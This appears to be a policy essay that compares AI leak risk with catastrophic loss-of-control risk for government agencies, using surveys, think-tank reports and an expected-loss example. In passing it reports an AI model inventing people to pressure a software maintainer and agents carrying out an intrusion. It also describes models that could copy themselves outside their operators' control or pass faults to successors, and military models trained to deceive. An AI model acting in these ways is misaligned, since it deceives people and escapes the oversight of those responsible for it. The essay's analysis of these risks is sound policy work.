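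Cody's argument about discipline is persuasive, but the dismissal of rogue AI is weaker. Cody gives no probability for either danger and associates AI that misleads people with AI that has become self-aware. By the time the article appeared, Claude Mythos 5 had already invented people to pressure a software maintainer, a deception that could work whether or not the model was self-aware. Cody also warns that the absence of a catastrophic breach so far doesn't mean there will never be one, and the same reasoning applies to losing control of AI.

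In October 2025, Mieke Eoyang, deputy assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy under President Biden, raised a similar concern about leaks in Politico Magazine's *‘Swarms of Killer Robots’*. Members of the military had already leaked large quantities of classified information, sometimes just to prove somebody wrong on a video game server, and Eoyang warned that people with access to AI could do this "on a much bigger scale".

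The interview with Eoyang is good evidence that a former senior official took leaks seriously, but extinction never came up, so it doesn't show how Eoyang would compare leaks with an existential risk. When asked what a disaster caused by internal misuse might look like, Eoyang also mentioned staff with access to weapons losing touch with reality after using AI, and military AI that escalates a conflict.

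People who distrust talk of extinction don't necessarily rank leaks as the top risk. Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the tech world was too busy imagining doomsdays to notice a real one, but Biddle meant war between nuclear powers.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

A small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a large chance of a small one, and some people who work closely with the technology think the chance is growing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that real danger was considerably closer than it had been in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. Siskind's complaint applies to Amodei too, because his company is building the technology, but the company's mixed motives don't make his warning false.

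The argument from irreversibility also applies to losing control. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, identifies two failures that might be difficult or impossible to reverse. A model might copy itself to outside systems and run there without its operators. Or a model that helps develop its successors might pass its faults on to them, and they might pass those faults on in turn.

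An agency's mandate determines what its staff must do, but not what matters most. A fire service has a duty to fight fires even if fire isn't the greatest danger to the town. Leaving other dangers to other institutions is reasonable only if one of those institutions is responsible for them and does the work.

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, thinks this is where governments fail. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she recalled that US officials had several separate warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, including a memo about people of interest at flight schools in Arizona. Nobody combined them into a picture that prompted action.

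Easterly wants AI company leaders and senior security officials to meet every week and identify the most dangerous plausible explanation for the latest incidents. One White House official would be accountable for what happened next. Easterly argues that people can support this without believing that catastrophe is likely, because any chance to prevent one will come before the evidence is complete.

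Easterly's other examples include the *Challenger* explosion and the Fukushima meltdown, and in every case the warnings turned out to be right. A fairer test would include warnings of disasters that never happened, since officials can't tell in advance which warnings are right. Easterly accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action, and holding a weekly meeting as a precaution takes little effort.

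By November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was responsible for the larger risk, at least on paper. He was chairing the White House task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. But Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, which have some of the most to lose from leaks, so the more immediate risk of leaks could still get most of the attention.

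### An expected-loss example

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. This example uses made-up figures, not estimates of the real risk, to show how the ranking can change with the assumptions.

Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that an AI system leaks something that gets 500 people killed, all of them citizens of the agency's country. The expected loss is 50 deaths a year:

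0.10 × 500 = 50

Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people worldwide, 400,000 of them citizens of that country. The chance of this is 0.01% in the next year, but it rises as AI systems become more capable, for a total of 1% over the next 24 years. The last row of the table shows the result if the 24-year chance is 0.1%.

| Whose deaths count | Period | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from leaks | Expected deaths from catastrophe |
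|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 1 year | 0.01% | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1 year | 0.01% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Citizens | 24 years | 1% | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Citizens | 24 years | 0.1% | 1,200 | 400 |

The first row fits an official with an annual budget and a duty to protect citizens, for whom leaks are slightly worse than the catastrophe. If foreigners count too, the catastrophe is 20 times as bad as the leaks. The catastrophe also ranks first if only citizens count but the official looks 24 years ahead, though leaks rank first again if the catastrophe is ten times less likely.

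Extinction is harder to outweigh because it would kill every citizen. In a country of 340 million people, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction over the 24 years means 3,400 expected deaths, almost three times as many as the leaks. This count excludes everybody who would have been born later. But nobody can reliably distinguish a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million, which would mean only 34 expected deaths. The ranking can therefore depend on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, although this is no reason to treat it as zero.

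Expected loss also leaves out what an agency can change. Suppose it could halve the number of leaks, saving 600 lives over 24 years. In the third row, it would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by 15%, from 1% to 0.85%, to save as many:

600 ÷ 4,000 = 0.15

A team that manages passwords probably can't reduce existential risk, but a government that can require AI companies to test their models might be able to. An agency can therefore reasonably put leaks first while the government as a whole puts existential risk first, provided that someone in government is working to reduce it.

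### What do security practitioners think?

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. About 87% had worked for the US government, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which hosts a public call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

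The researchers sent 350 invitations, mostly through professional networks, and asked participants to suggest others. They offered $150 for completing the survey. They acknowledge that the sample isn't representative and may include too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, while 16% named intelligence and 16% named cybersecurity, so relatively few participants specialised in protecting secrets.

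The researchers asked participants to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security. The most common choices were:

| Threat | Participants who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% |

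In this table, the item closest to leaks tied with the item closest to losing control, so the answers don't support ranking either above the other. Participants also seemed not very worried about aggregation. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reports that 87% agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6% put this in their top three.

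The median participant put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. About a quarter of participants saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most participants put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The survey's best-known finding compares the risk of catastrophe participants expected with the risk they thought society should tolerate in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the expected risk in a higher range than the acceptable one and 16% put both in the same range, so 61% expected a risk at or above their own limit.

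That is about 34 people, or 31% of everyone surveyed. The press release reported the 61% without mentioning that it applied only to a smaller group. It also stated that 33% of participants expected AI to escape human control, when 33% was the median probability they gave. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described participants as "very confident" that this would happen. A median estimate of 33% doesn't support that description.

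Even after these corrections, it is hard to argue that security professionals dismiss catastrophic risk. Respondents took losing control of AI very seriously, although most thought extinction unlikely. Many apparently expected that people could lose control without millions of deaths. The survey closed on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion that OpenAI's agents turned out to have carried out, so the same people might be more worried now.

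The survey suggests another reason why agencies say so little about catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that participants saw no institutional way to act on a sign that control was slipping. Officials may therefore worry about a danger but have no procedure, budget or office for dealing with it, whereas they have all three for a leaked password.

### Do the two risks compete?

Many of the same controls reduce both risks. An agent that can't reach the internet can't post a war plan there or copy itself to an outside server. CNAS notes that many of the same tools can detect and limit both models compromised by an adversary and misaligned models, which pursue objectives their operators did not intend. The think tank recommends exercises in which testers play a model working against its operators and look for ways past the controls. These exercises would also reveal many of the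 ways an agent could accidentally leak data.

A leak could also contribute to a catastrophe, for example by giving a hostile group the design of a biological weapon. Some survey participants warned that poor cybersecurity could enable the theft of weapon designs and model weights, as well as a loss of control.

But the overlap is incomplete. A misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on its faults without sending out any protected data, so limits on outgoing data would not stop it. Access limits may also weaken over time, because a model that is good at analysis becomes more valuable when it can read more. CNAS already sees growing pressure to relax these limits as models improve.

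Institutions sometimes have to choose which risk to fund. Reviewing file permissions doesn't help researchers understand why models learn the wrong objectives, and CNAS expects competition between AI companies to leave research on that question underfunded. Other budget decisions harm work on both risks. The Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. CISA protects federal networks from theft and is one of three agencies responsible for setting up a classified process for testing AI models.

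Publishing the details of a model's misbehavior on a classified network could help other developers find the same fault, but it could also show an adversary how to trigger it. The government has kept most details of the NSA's Mythos tests secret for a similar reason, so outside researchers can learn little from them. One compromise is to give independent evaluators security clearances and let them publish general findings without naming the systems involved.

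The military also needs models to behave in ways that developers usually train them to avoid. CNAS's examples are withholding information from users without the right clearance and deceiving others to protect an operation. Training has to keep this behaviour from spreading to situations where nobody has authorised it. Safety examiners may also find it harder to trust a model that has learned to deceive some people.

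The largest conflict is over speed, which can take priority over both risks. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) told its leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It set a goal of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their public release. Offices that refuse the chief AI office's request for data have seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official. The memo limits the release of data to cleared users with a valid purpose, but the deadline for justifying a refusal makes it easier to approve requests.

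The memo also lists testing and certification among the policies that can block rapid adoption. Lopez reported that Hegseth called barriers in these areas "operational risks" and set up a team that can waive requirements that aren't in law. Tests can reveal whether an agent leaks passwords or resists its operators, so skipping them increases both risks. The Pentagon's leaders have in effect ranked delay as a greater risk than misalignment, and they are also loosening some of the controls that prevent leaks.

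However, better security could speed up adoption. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that many government agencies are delaying the use of AI agents because the agents are hard to control. An official who cares only about speed therefore has a reason to fund access limits and monitoring. But if those controls make leaks rare, agencies may feel safe enough to give models much more authority, even though preventing leaks does little to show how the models would use that authority.
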